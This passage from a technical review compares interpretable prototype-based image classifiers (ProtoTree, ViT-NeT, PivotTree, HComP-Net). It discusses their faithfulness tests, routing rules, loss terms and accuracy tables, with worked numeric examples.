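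The leaf is a plausible shortcut because it fits the way people photograph terns. But the crop alone cannot show whether the network relies on the leaf or the rectangle was badly placed beside a catbird. If the rectangle is wrong, replacing the prototype could remove a working test. Running PRP on the node or blacking out the leaf would help settle this, and should come before any change.

Xu-Darme and colleagues propose tracing the similarity score back through the network with PRP or SmoothGrads and cropping around the 2% most important pixels. This needs no retraining and leaves every prediction unchanged. In a longer version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) report that PRP takes about 1.4 times as much computation as SmoothGrads. CaBRNet, the library that rebuilt ProtoTree,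 offers both methods. The repair gives better pictures, but the 7% figure suggests that many will still be incomplete.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, took the best-matching prototype for each bird photograph and drew a box around the top tenth of its upsampled similarity map. They then used an optimisation procedure to make small changes to the pixels outside the box, over 40 rounds, to weaken the match as much as possible. If the box contained all the evidence, these changes should not affect the match. Sacha and colleagues measured how far the box moved, how much the similarity dropped, how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one, and how much accuracy the model lost.

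They tested ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and two other prototype networks, and in all of them pixels outside the box could alter the match. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except the movement of the box. This is a worst-case test because it searches for harmful changes that ordinary photographs may never contain. The deletion test shows that pixels inside the box often don't affect the match.

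Sacha and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in training. Their method passes each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the active region masked, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. They combine this with training photographs in which random rectangles are grey or noisy. ProtoTree improved about as much as ProtoPNet did, but training took roughly 40% longer. Unlike PRP, this method changes the model itself, so that a small box more accurately shows what the node responds to.

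*Keep the Faith* (2023) proposes a third remedy, which divides the similarity score among the pixels using Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing out a joint result. It focuses on ProtoPNet and mentions ProtoTree only as a possible application. Users may not notice any of these problems. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 89.56% of ProtoTree's prototypes interpretable, but a clear picture can still show the wrong region.

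### Turns that rest on a missing part

The deletion test covered only right turns, where the prototype counts as present. When a photograph goes left, there is no matching region to show, because all 49 of its patches are far from the prototype. To check a left turn, a person has to search the whole photograph and confirm that nothing in it resembles the prototype. They also can't tell whether an eye stripe, for example, is missing because the species has none or because the bird has turned its head.

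One path can contain several such steps. In a balanced tree of depth 8, the path to a leaf has four left turns and four right turns on average. Every binary tree also has one leaf that an input reaches by turning left at every node. If the species at that leaf has no other leaf, the tree's explanation for it consists only of parts that were not found in the image.

Unfamiliar objects would also tend to reach that leaf. If a photograph of a bicycle were at a distance of 5 from every prototype, each left branch would get a weight of 0.993. After eight nodes the leaf would hold 0.95 of the total weight, and the tree would confidently classify the bicycle as a bird.

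Nauta and colleagues see the use of absence as an advantage over ProtoPNet. It reduces the number of prototypes, because one red-chest prototype can count for the tanager and against the crow. They also argue that it mimics human reasoning better, as in *Guess Who?*, but this argument is weaker. A player who hears that the person has no glasses knows exactly what is missing, because the question used a word. ProtoTree uses a picture instead, and someone who misunderstands the picture will also misunderstand its absence, with no second crop to correct the mistake.

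### Colour, shape or texture

Even a well-placed crop leaves open which property of the part produced the match. Nauta and colleagues concede that it is not always clear why the network found two patches similar. On the path for a Tree Swallow, the sixth prototype could have matched the bird's white chest or a curved branch. (The later tests on people measure how far human and model similarity diverge.)

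They also found that prototypes near the root are sometimes less clear than those near the leaves. They attribute this to the binary structure, since a single patch at the root has to divide all the species into two groups, and suggest giving nodes several branches and several prototypes. Projection can't help much at the root either. It takes a node's picture only from species found below that node, which excludes almost nothing at the root but leaves just two species to choose from at a node directly above two leaves. Region size doesn't seem to be the cause, because Xu-Darme and colleagues found no link between a prototype's depth and the area its match depended on.

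For unclear matches, the ProtoTree paper points to a method from Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They make five altered copies of a photograph. One has shifted colours, one has less saturation, one has less contrast, one has wavy distortions that change shapes, and one has had its fine texture smoothed away. They tune the alterations so that each moves the network's output by the same average distance. The importance of a property is then

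importance = similarity in the original − similarity in the altered copy

with both similarities taken at the same cell. To describe a prototype in general, they average this difference over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that resemble the prototype. Without the weights, photographs that lack the part would drag every score towards zero.

Some results contradicted what the pictures appeared to show. One prototype looked like webbed feet, but colour mattered most, and the photographs from other species that matched it best had red feet. Another seemed to show a red eye, but colour mattered little, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye.

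Nauta, Jutte and colleagues tested the method on ProtoPNet and mention ProtoTree only as a model it could be applied to. It would suit a tree well, because the similarity at a node is also the weight of the right branch. If shifting the colours lowered that weight from 0.90 to 0.40, the colour change alone would have moved most of the weight to the left branch.

The method alters the whole photograph, so a change in the background could also lower the score, and smoothing the texture can blur shapes. The evidence that the scores are stable is unclear. The paper treats very small p-values from a Welch t-test as confirmation that training and test photographs give the same scores, but small p-values in that test normally indicate a difference. CaBRNet includes a version of the method that alters only the region found by PRP or a similar method, and then everything except that region, but Xu-Darme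 and colleagues do not report results from it for ProtoTree.

### Misreading one node in eight

The longer a path is, the more likely a person is to misread at least one of its nodes. If a person interprets each node correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chances multiply as branch weights do, and the person reads a whole eight-node path correctly 43% of the time. If left turns are harder, with 80% read correctly, and the path has four turns of each kind, this falls to 27%. These rates are invented. High fidelity between the hard and soft trees doesn't show how accurately people read the nodes, because fidelity compares the trees' labels and not the pictures.

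A reader who takes one wrong branch usually ends up at the wrong species, as the tree itself does, but a reader who misjudges one row of a ProtoPNet score sheet may still pick the right species.

Assuming that errors at different nodes are independent is also pessimistic. A person confused by one crop may well be confused by the next, and when errors cluster on the same people or photographs, more paths are entirely correct for the same average accuracy per node. An experiment would therefore have to ask people to follow whole paths, since accuracy on single nodes does not determine how often they reach the right leaf.

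## ViT-NeT and PivotTree: two other ways to build the tree

ProtoTree makes about eight comparisons to classify a bird, and a person can misread any of them. ViT-NeT and PivotTree both allow shorter paths. ViT-NeT gives every leaf its own classifier, so the tree doesn't need a leaf for each class. PivotTree compares the input with whole training examples instead of patches and makes at most four decisions in its published tests.

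### A tree on top of a transformer

*ViT-NeT* (Kim, Ko and Nam, 2022) puts a tree much like ProtoTree on top of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Each layer updates every vector with information from all the others, in proportions called attention weights. Researchers often display these weights as heat maps. Kim and colleagues object to this because each layer focuses on different patches and averaging the layers can hide important signals, so they use the tree to explain the prediction instead.

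Each node of the tree holds one prototype. The node finds the patch vector closest to the prototype and converts the distance into a similarity score with ProtoPNet's formula. This score can exceed 1, so ViT-NeT limits it to the range from 0 to 1. The result is the weight of the right branch, and the left branch gets the rest. If the model cuts off scores above 1, an image whose closest patch is less than about 0.76 from the prototype goes right with full weight. The table compares these weights with those from ProtoTree's exponential rule.

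| Distance to the closest patch | Right weight, ProtoTree | Right weight, ViT-NeT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

ViT-NeT and ProtoTree produce different vectors, so a distance of 1 may not mean the same thing in both. But their routing rules also have different shapes, which affects the displayed path. In ViT-NeT, a clear match sends all the weight to the right branch, but some weight still goes right when the prototype is clearly absent. The closest patch has to be about 10 away for the left branch to get a weight of 0.99, compared with 4.6 in ProtoTree. Paths with many left turns therefore lose weight to other branches more easily.

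ViT-NeT also changes the patches as they move down the tree. Every edge between a node and its child has a module that transforms the patch vectors before the child compares them with its own prototype, whereas all nodes in ProtoTree use the same grid of patches. By the third level of ViT-NeT, a patch has passed through the transformer and two more modules, which makes it harder to say which part of the photograph it describes. Kim and colleagues' formulas show these transformations, although Li and colleagues class ViT-NeT among the trees that pass features along their edges unchanged.

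### Leaves that can predict any class

A ProtoTree leaf stores one fixed set of class probabilities, whereas a ViT-NeT leaf computes them for each image by adding the scores of two linear classifiers. One classifier uses the patches that came down the path, reduced to a single vector by keeping the largest value in each position. The other uses the transformer's original output, averaged over all the image's patches. The leaf normalises the sum and applies a softmax, and the tree averages the predictions of all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities.

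The second classifier receives the same input whichever way the nodes route the photograph, so a leaf could classify a tanager correctly even if every node above it had sent the photograph down the wrong branch.

Suppose a tree has one node and two leaves. In one photograph, the closest patch is at a distance of 1 from the prototype, so the right branch gets 0.69. The right leaf gives the tanager a probability of 0.90 and the left leaf gives it 0.85, for a total of 0.88. If the part that the prototype represents is missing and the closest patch is at a distance of 3, the right branch gets only 0.11, and the path displayed as the explanation switches to the left. If the leaves' probabilities stay the same, the tanager's total falls only slightly, to 0.86.

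Fidelity would not reveal this problem. In the example, both leaves give the same label as the full tree, so the most probable leaf always does too. A better test would send each photograph to a random leaf and count how many labels change. If few do, the route has little effect on the label.

Li and colleagues call such leaves "experts" and argue that they remove the pressure on the nodes to learn anything meaningful, since training does not penalize a wrong turn if the leaf still predicts correctly. They tested trees without prototypes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the same architecture, a tree with expert leaves was much more accurate than trees with fixed leaves. When they had the training procedure search for the best architecture with expert leaves, the tree often collapsed into a single branch, which is an ordinary flat classifier, and this gave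 the highest accuracy. These experiments did not include ViT-NeT, but they suggest that its leaves could do most of the classification without the tree.

Their survey also says ViT-NeT can predict from a single path, but it gives no accuracy for that mode, and Kim and colleagues' formula sums over all the leaves. *ViTree* (2024) objects that soft trees such as ProtoTree and ViT-NeT lose the clarity of a single path, and proposes a transformer tree that follows only one. The objection is weak against ProtoTree, whose most probable leaf almost always gives the same label as the full tree, but stronger against ViT-NeT, where even a path with most of the weight ends in a classifier that the user can't inspect.

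### Accuracy, and the objection to the extra parameters

ViT-NeT's published accuracy on the 200 bird species is 91.7%, compared with 82.2% for ProtoTree. A rerun reported on a George Washington University blog (2024) got 91.6%, and three other recent classifiers in the same exercise scored between 91.3% and 93.0%.

The tree is probably not the main reason for that gap. The training recipe on the code page, *ViT NeT*, starts from a Swin Transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and uses photographs of 448 by 448 pixels, which have four times as many pixels as ProtoTree's.

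Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, compared the models by training each one on the same three transformers, with photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and searching for good settings for every model. Their model, ProtoPFormer, uses flat scoring with two sets of prototypes, one for the whole object and one for its parts. The table gives accuracy (%) on the smallest transformer, averaged over six runs, and the number of parameters in the bird models.

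| Model | Birds | Dogs | Cars | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without prototypes | 80.57 | 81.05 | 86.21 | 5.56 |
| ProtoTree | 68.50 | 68.46 | 70.02 | 5.70 |
| ViT-NeT | 81.98 | 80.96 | 88.41 | 10.42 |
| ProtoPFormer | 82.26 | 82.20 | 88.48 | 6.33 |

ViT-NeT performed about as well as the plain transformer, ranging from 0.95 points worse on dogs to 2.2 points better on cars across all three transformers. ProtoTree was 12 to 17 points worse than the plain transformer in every comparison. Part of its shortfall may come from tuning, since ProtoTree also did badly on some convolutional networks in Moffett and colleagues' tests. But the difference between the two trees fits the account of the leaves given above, since a classifier that takes the whole photograph as input can match the transformer whatever the nodes do.

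Xue and colleagues object that ViT-NeT uses the transformer only to extract features, that its interpretability comes mainly from the tree, and that the tree adds many parameters. The first objection is true, but it applies to most prototype models, including ProtoTree with its ResNet50. A more important question is whether a transformer's patch vectors describe separate parts of the image. Xue and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's prototypes on a transformer often responded to the background, because each vector absorbs information from the whole image. ViT-NeT's prototypes for two dog breeds responded to grass.

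The grass is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xue and colleagues located it by enlarging the similarity map, the same method that misplaced many of ProtoTree's pictures. They also found that projecting prototypes onto real patches lowers accuracy on transformers, and left projection out of their model. A tree built on a transformer may therefore be less accurate if its nodes show real examples.

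The complaint about parameters is correct. On the smallest transformer, ViT-NeT's tree adds 4.86 million parameters, an increase of 87%, while ProtoTree adds 0.14 million. On a transformer about four times as large, ViT-NeT's increase falls to 23%, so the extra computation may be tolerable. The harm to the explanation is more serious, because most of ViT-NeT's added parameters are probably in the edge modules and leaf classifiers, which no picture shows. Most of ProtoTree's are prototypes and leaf probabilities, which a person can look at.

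The parameter counts also give some idea of the tree's depth. The bird model has 200 classes and 0.34 million more parameters than the dog model, which has 120 classes. That is about 4,250 parameters per class, or 0.85 million for all 200 species, which leaves about 4 million that do not depend on the number of classes. A full tree of depth 8 has 510 edges, so each edge module could have at most about 8,000 parameters, the size of a 90 by 90 matrix. The tree was probably much shallower, which is possible because every leaf can predict any species.

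### Splitting on whole training examples

Cascione, Setzu and Guidotti introduced PivotTree in 2024. Each node holds a real training example, called a *pivot*, and sends an input left or right according to how similar it is to the pivot. The method uses no patches or learned prototypes. *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (Cascione, Setzu and colleagues, 2026) extended PivotTree with new kinds of split and with forests.

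Their example uses the iris dataset, which gives four measurements for each flower from three species. The tree has two pivots:

1. If the flower's similarity to pivot 0 is above 0.89, classify it as versicolor.
2. Otherwise, if its similarity to pivot 1 is above 0.85, classify it as virginica.
3. Otherwise, classify it as setosa.

A flower with similarities of 0.80 and 0.88 fails the first test, passes the second and is classified as virginica. The tree uses hard routing during both training and prediction, so the path shown is its entire calculation.

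An ordinary decision tree can classify the same flowers with two rules about petal length and width, which are easier to understand than pivots. Pivots are more useful when people can't interpret the individual numbers, such as the 512 that a network produces for a photograph.

PivotTree accepts any data that can be represented as a list of numbers. For text, Cascione and colleagues used a language model that turns each document into 768 numbers. For images, they used convolutional networks already trained to classify the same dataset, and took the vector just before the final layer. They measured similarity by the straight-line distance between vectors.

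### How the tree chooses its pivots

Training starts by computing the similarity between every pair of training examples. At each node, the algorithm picks two candidates from each class among the examples that have reached that node. The *discriminative* pivot is the example whose similarity scores best separate the classes. The *descriptive* pivot is the most typical member of its class, meaning the one with the highest total similarity to the rest.

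"Best" means the largest drop in impurity. One standard measure, Gini impurity, is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. Suppose ten flowers reach a node, five versicolor and five virginica, so the impurity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The algorithm tries two versicolor flowers as pivots:

| Candidate | Flowers above the threshold | Flowers below | Average impurity afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
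| Flower A | 4 versicolor | 1 versicolor, 5 virginica | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Flower B | 4 versicolor, 1 virginica | 1 versicolor, 4 virginica | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Flower A becomes the discriminative pivot for versicolor. The algorithm repeats the search for virginica, splits the node with the best candidate overall, and continues on each side until it reaches the maximum depth.

The 2026 extension adds two kinds of split that use a pair of pivots. An *oblique* split compares a weighted sum of two similarities with a threshold. A *proximity* split uses pivots from two different classes and sends the input to the side of the closer one, without a threshold.

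Cascione and colleagues prefer proximity splits for images and text because people find relative similarity more intuitive to judge than absolute distance. This seems right, since a person can look at two photographs and decide which one a new bird resembles more, but can't tell whether its similarity to one of them is above 0.89. A proximity split also gives each branch its own picture, whereas a left turn in a ProtoTree or a single-pivot tree means that the input lacked a close enough match. The weakness of a proximity split is that it always picks a branch, even when the input resembles neither pivot, such as a photograph of a bicycle compared with two birds.

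Proximity splits take longer to train when there are many classes, presumably because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. With two candidates per class, two classes give 4 pairs from different classes and ten classes give 180. Both kinds of tree took about 70 seconds to train on 13,314 examples in two classes. On 9,929 images of digits in ten classes, the single-pivot tree took 64 seconds and the proximity tree took 295.

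### What four decisions can do

Cascione and colleagues tested the method on 45 datasets: 20 tabular, 10 time series, 9 image and 6 text. They limited the trees to a depth of 2, 3 or 4 and to 20 pivots. The table gives the average F1 score, weighted by class size, and the average number of pivots.

| Model | Tabular | Images | Time series | Text | All | Pivots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.72 | – |
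| PivotTree, one pivot per node | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 9 |
| PivotTree, proximity | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 12 |
| PivotTree, oblique | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 13 |
| Nearest neighbours, similarities to pivots | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 13 |
| Nearest neighbours, original data | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | – |

PivotTree performs about as well as an ordinary decision tree, with no significant difference between them in a statistical test across the datasets. This makes it a reasonable choice for images and text, where an ordinary tree tests numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

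The fifth row tests a flat list of similarities instead of a sequence. Here PivotTree only selected the pivots, and a nearest-neighbour classifier then used each input's similarities to all of them at once. This scored 0.93 on images, against 0.69 for the tree that uses one pivot at a time. Around 15 similarity scores are therefore enough to classify these images almost as well as the full vectors do, and the tree's short sequence of thresholds discards much of the information in those scores.

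The sequence itself may not cause the gap. Five of the nine image datasets have between 8 and 11 classes, and a tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so it has little room for a second route to any class. The image trees also had only about 7 pivots on average. RIPPER, which learns lists of rules, scored 0.91 on the same image vectors with up to 32 rules, although its rules are unreadable because they refer to individual positions in the vector. A deeper PivotTree might close much of the gap, but its paths would be longer. All of these datasets have far fewer classes than the 200 species that ProtoTree handles, and the one called "birds" has only two.

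### Forests of pivot trees

Combining 100 trees by majority vote raised the image score of proximity trees from 0.73 to 0.93, close to the 0.94 of an ordinary random forest. Single-pivot trees improved only to 0.76, though they reached 0.86 when each tree was trained on a random tenth of the data. The forests helped little outside images. On tabular data the proximity forest scored 0.78, slightly below the single tree's 0.80, and on text it scored 0.54, compared with 0.58 for the single tree.

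The gain on images comes with a large loss in readability. One proximity tree requires at most four comparisons, involving eight pictures. A hundred such trees require up to 400 comparisons and 800 pictures, many of which may be repeats, and the reader then has to count votes. An ensemble of five ProtoTrees requires about 45 decisions.

Cascione and colleagues tried to shrink the forests by breaking them into single splits, or *stumps*, and keeping only those that divided their examples fairly evenly. A split that sends 6 examples one way and 9 the other has a balance score of 6/15, or 0.4, and the minimum balance score they allowed varied between 0.1 and 0.45. Combining the stumps by majority vote worked badly, with an image score of 0.36 for proximity stumps. A logistic regression, which gives each stump a weight and adds them up, restored the score to 0.93 but needed 168 stumps on average.

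That second version adds up 168 weighted answers, so it is no longer a tree but a form of flat scoring, with yes-or-no terms instead of similarities. The researchers concede that the expected reduction in complexity did not occur for many methods and data types, and they leave how to explain the forests to future work.

### ViT-NeT and PivotTree compared

| | ViT-NeT | PivotTree |
|---|---|---|
| What a node holds | One learned prototype, compared with patches that the edge modules have changed | One or two whole training examples |
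| Routing | Soft, with a prediction averaged over all leaves | Hard |
| Length of a path | Free of the number of classes, probably well under 8 | At most 4 decisions in the published tests |
| What a leaf holds | A classifier for every class | A label |
| Basis for the claim of interpretability | Experiments on image benchmarks | The number of pivots |

PivotTree has the clearer advantage in faithfulness, because its path and leaf determine the label exactly. It also avoids ProtoTree's badly placed crops, because each node shows the complete example that the tree compared. But a whole photograph doesn't show the reader where to look. The network may place two birds close together because of plumage, pose or background, and Cascione and colleagues acknowledge that users must understand the similarity measure to interpret the tree.

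Both designs also do much of the classification outside the visible tree. ViT-NeT does it in the leaf classifiers at the end of the path, while PivotTree starts from a network that has already learned to tell the same classes apart. Nearest neighbours alone score 0.94 on that network's image vectors, so the network has done the difficult part before the tree uses its first pivot.

Neither paper tests its claim of interpretability by measuring how people use the trees. In its abstract, *ViT-NeT* (2022) offers a "human-friendly interpretation" and supports this with accuracy and interpretability comparisons on image datasets. Cascione and colleagues use the number of pivots as a proxy for interpretability, reasoning that fewer examples are easier to take in. Pivot counts are a plausible way to compare trees of similar design, but they cannot rank a tree with 12 pivots in proximity pairs against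 one with 9 pivots and numerical thresholds, because people read the two kinds of split differently. Researchers could compare them through forward simulation, by measuring how accurately people predict which branch the model takes at each kind of split.

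## HComP-Net: finding traits shared by related species

Like HPnet, HComP-Net (Hierarchy aligned Commonality through Prototypical Networks) uses a tree supplied in advance, but its tree represents evolution. The leaves are living species, and each internal node is the common ancestor of the species below it. Manogaran and colleagues attach prototypes to every branch. The prototypes for a group of species should show features that all its members have and their closest relatives lack.

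A *synapomorphy* is a feature that members of a group share because they inherited it from their most recent common ancestor. People usually define and measure these features by hand, and the measurements are often hard to reproduce. Manogaran and colleagues want to propose candidates directly from photographs. They treat the pictures of these candidates as the main result and the predicted species as secondary, whereas work on prototype classifiers usually puts the prediction first.

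### How a prototype becomes over-specific

A prototype for a group is *over-specific* if it matches only one or a few of the species in the group. Manogaran and colleagues give the example of the cat family, where one prototype might match the lion's mane and another the bobcat's spotted back. Together, these prototypes can identify every cat in the data, but neither shows a trait that all the cats share.

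Ordinary training allows this. Suppose a node has to separate cats from dogs. The cats are a lion, a bobcat and a tiger, and the cat class has three prototypes. The table gives invented squared distances from each prototype to the closest patch in a photograph of each animal.

| Photograph | Mane | Spotted back | Stripes | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Bobcat | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
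| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The clustering term that Hase and colleagues use in HPnet is the sum of the last column, 0.3. If the cat class had a prototype for a short muzzle instead, at a squared distance of 0.2 from all three cats, the term would be 0.6. Training would therefore favour the mane, the spots and the stripes.

The classification loss doesn't correct this. Under HPnet's similarity formula, with every weight at 1, each cat scores 3.21 for "cat". If all three dog prototypes are at a squared distance of 2, it scores 1.22 for "dog". The node then gives "cat" a probability of 0.88 for every cat, so it classifies them all correctly without using any feature they share.

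### The decision at each node

HComP-Net starts from ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network that Manogaran and colleagues modified to produce a 26 by 26 grid of patches, compared with 7 by 7 in HPnet and ProtoTree. Every node uses the same grid and has ten prototypes for each of its children. The bird tree has 190 species and 184 internal nodes, so it has 373 branches and about 3,730 prototypes. A flat model with ten prototypes per species would have 1,900.

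At each node, the model compares every patch of the photograph with all of the node's prototypes and uses a softmax to turn each patch's similarities into shares that add up to 1. A prototype's score for the photograph is its largest share in any patch. A score of 0.9 means that some patch is far more similar to this prototype than to the node's other prototypes, though the match may not be close.

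Each child's total *s* is the sum of its ten prototypes' scores, multiplied by nonnegative weights, and its logit is log(*s*² + 1). If one child has two matches, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 2 and 1, its *s* is 2.6 and its logit is 2.05. If the other child has only one weak match, with a score of 0.1 and a weight of 2, its logit is 0.04. A softmax over the two logits gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

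HComP-Net never counts a missing part as evidence, because it is meant to find features that related species share. Manogaran and colleagues consider ProtoTree unsuitable for this purpose because it relies on the absence of a part at every left turn and can't use a known tree.

As in HPnet, the model multiplies the probabilities along each path and predicts the species with the largest product. Paths in the bird tree have 3 to 25 decisions, whereas ProtoTree's had at most 9 for nearly the same set of birds. Each two-way node also has up to 20 prototypes to check, so a full explanation is much longer than ProtoTree's.

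### Losses for shared features

Manogaran and colleagues borrow two loss terms from PIP-Net, a flat prototype network. The *alignment loss* uses two altered copies of each photograph:

alignment loss = −average of log(*z*′ · *z*″)

Here *z*′ and *z*″ are the lists of shares for the same patch in the two copies, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The loss is zero only if both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. This trains the network to ignore changes that don't affect what a patch shows, and makes each prototype respond to a small area.

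The model could satisfy the alignment loss by assigning every patch to one prototype. The *tanh loss* prevents this by requiring each prototype to respond to at least one photograph in each training batch:

tanh loss = −log tanh(sum of the prototype's scores over the batch)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the loss is large when the sum is near zero and almost nothing when the sum is above 2. One species can supply the whole sum, so the tanh loss alone does not discourage over-specific prototypes. The *over-specificity loss* applies the same formula to each species below the branch and adds the results:

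over-specificity loss = −Σ log tanh(sum of the prototype's scores over photographs of one species)

The table compares two prototypes for cats, with one photograph of each species in the batch. The scores are again invented.

| Prototype | Lion | Bobcat | Tiger | Tanh loss | Over-specificity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 6.29 |
| Short muzzle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.23 |

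The tanh losses differ by only 0.23, whereas the over-specificity losses differ by 5.06, and nearly all of that difference comes from the bobcat and the tiger. In the bird experiments a batch holds 256 photographs, an average of about 1.3 per species, so a prototype often has to match the only photograph of a species in the batch.

A feature shared by a group's species doesn't help identify the group if the neighbouring group has it too, as with four legs in cats and dogs. The *discriminative loss* adds up the prototype's highest score for each species on the sibling branches. If the muzzle prototype scored 0.1 on a wolf and 0.2 on a fox, its loss would be 0.3, while a prototype for legs that scored 0.9 on both would have a loss of 1.8. An *orthogonality loss* pushes a node's prototypes to point in different directions, so that they capture different features, and the usual cross-entropy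 loss trains the node to choose the right child.

These terms define a trait more loosely than a biologist would. They compare a group only with its sister group, so a prototype can satisfy them with a feature that evolved in the group's ancestor or with one that an earlier ancestor had and the sister group later lost. Only the first kind is a synapomorphy. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with more distant relatives, which the discriminative loss doesn't include.

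### Masking what the species do not share

Large groups of birds may have no local feature in common, and forcing the model to find one would harm classification. Manogaran and colleagues therefore add a *mask*, a number close to 0 or 1 for each prototype, that marks which prototypes to discard as over-specific. The mask depends on the prototype's highest score for each species below its branch, and the model multiplies these scores together. The short muzzle gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, while the mane gets 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002. With *M* for the mask and the constants from the paper,

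mask loss = *M* × (0.5 − 2 × product)

The bracket is negative when the product is above 0.25, so the loss is lowest when *M* is 1 and the prototype stays. Below 0.25, the loss is lowest when *M* is 0.

In the paper's example, a node has three seabirds: the Red-legged Kittiwake, Heermann's Gull and the Western Gull. The mask removes a prototype for long legs because that prototype barely responds to the kittiwake, whose legs are shorter. The mask keeps another prototype that responds to the white crown of all three.

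In Manogaran and colleagues' formula, the ratio of two hand-chosen constants fixes the module's threshold at 0.25, although they say that the module learns a suitable threshold during training. This threshold is stricter for larger groups, since a prototype needs an average score of about 0.63 to be kept for three species and about 0.93 for eighteen. In the appendix, applying a fixed threshold to a similar score after training masked 16.66% of the prototypes, and the rest had the same average quality as those kept by the learned mask.

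The mask also affects faithfulness, because a display of only the shared traits leaves out some of the evidence behind the decision. Masked prototypes still take part in the classification, which is why masking doesn't reduce accuracy. The mask removed 16.53% of the bird prototypes from the display. Most of these probably represent groups of species, since a prototype for a single species doesn't have to appear in any others. If all of them do, the mask hides about a third of the group prototypes. The paper doesn't report how much the masked prototypes contribute to the scores.

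### Accuracy on five trees

Manogaran and colleagues tested HComP-Net on birds from CUB-200-2011, fish, *Heliconius* butterflies, spiders and turtles. They removed the background from the bird photographs so that no prototype could represent a habitat. The table gives the percentage of photographs each model classified correctly. INTR is a transformer that explains its predictions with attention maps. Only HComP-Net and HPnet use the tree.

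| Tree (number of classes) | HComP-Net | HPnet | ConvNeXt-tiny | PIP-Net | ProtoPNet | INTR | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (190) | 70.01 | 36.18 | 84.23 | 83.38 | 75.80 | 69.22 | 74.18 |
| Butterflies (30) | 97.35 | 94.69 | 96.28 | 97.87 | 96.82 | 95.53 | 95.76 |
| Fish (38) | 90.80 | 77.51 | 91.73 | 93.58 | 91.11 | 86.73 | 86.63 |
| Spiders (113) | 76.19 | 5.85 | 84.05 | 83.45 | 74.17 | 78.91 | 74.17 |
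| Turtles (41) | 58.26 | 6.38 | 69.56 | 67.24 | 61.74 | 58.64 | 56.23 |

HComP-Net is far more accurate than HPnet on every tree except the butterfly tree, which is the shallowest, with at most five decisions on a path. On butterflies and fish it matches ConvNeXt-tiny, the network it is built on, but it is 14 points less accurate on birds and 11 on turtles. Manogaran and colleagues say accuracy was not their main aim, since a model can gain accuracy from whole-body shape or from biases in the photographs, and neither gives a local trait.

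Accuracy on birds was stable, averaging 70.63% over five training runs from different starting values, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Doubling the prototypes from 10 to 20 per child gave a similar accuracy of 69.99%. However, the paper lists only training and validation photographs, so the team apparently chose some settings using the same images on which it reported accuracy.

### Do the prototypes show the same part?

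A prototype for a group should respond to the same body part in every species. Manogaran and colleagues measure this with *part purity*. For each species in the group, they take the ten photographs that score highest for the prototype and crop a 32-by-32-pixel square around each match. CUB-200-2011 records the positions of 15 body parts, so they can count how often each part falls inside these squares.

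Suppose that, in ten photographs of each of three species, the crown falls inside the region a prototype highlights 9, 8 and 9 times, and the eye 10, 10 and 3 times. Each part's score is its lowest share across the species, so the crown gets 0.8 and the eye gets 0.3. The prototype's purity is the higher score, 0.8. A prototype that shows the eye in two species and a foot in the third therefore scores poorly.

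HPnet's prototypes had an average purity of 0.14, compared with 0.72 for HComP-Net's, or 0.77 after masking. The prototypes the mask removed averaged 0.29, so it mostly removes prototypes that don't stay on one body part. HPnet's coarse grid doesn't explain its low purity. With a finer grid of 28 by 28 patches, HPnet's purity stayed at 0.14 and its accuracy fell to 20.68%.

The averages cover all the prototypes, and about half of HComP-Net's belong to single species. Those prototypes don't have to match across species, so they could raise the average, and the paper gives no separate figure for the prototypes shared by groups of species. Part purity, like all such measures, also depends only on where a prototype matches. A prototype that always lands on the head may respond to the head's colour in one species and its outline in another. The place where a match appears on the grid may also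 not be the region that produced it, as the deletion tests on ProtoTree showed. Manogaran and colleagues report no such test for HComP-Net.

### Which losses do the work

Manogaran and colleagues also trained the bird model without some of its losses. "Contrastive losses" in the table means the alignment and tanh losses from PIP-Net.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Part purity | Part purity after masking | Masked (%) |
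|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70.01 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 16.53 |
| No over-specificity loss | 58.32 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 21.42 |
| No discriminative loss | 65.99 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 10.95 |
| No contrastive losses | 81.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 8.36 |

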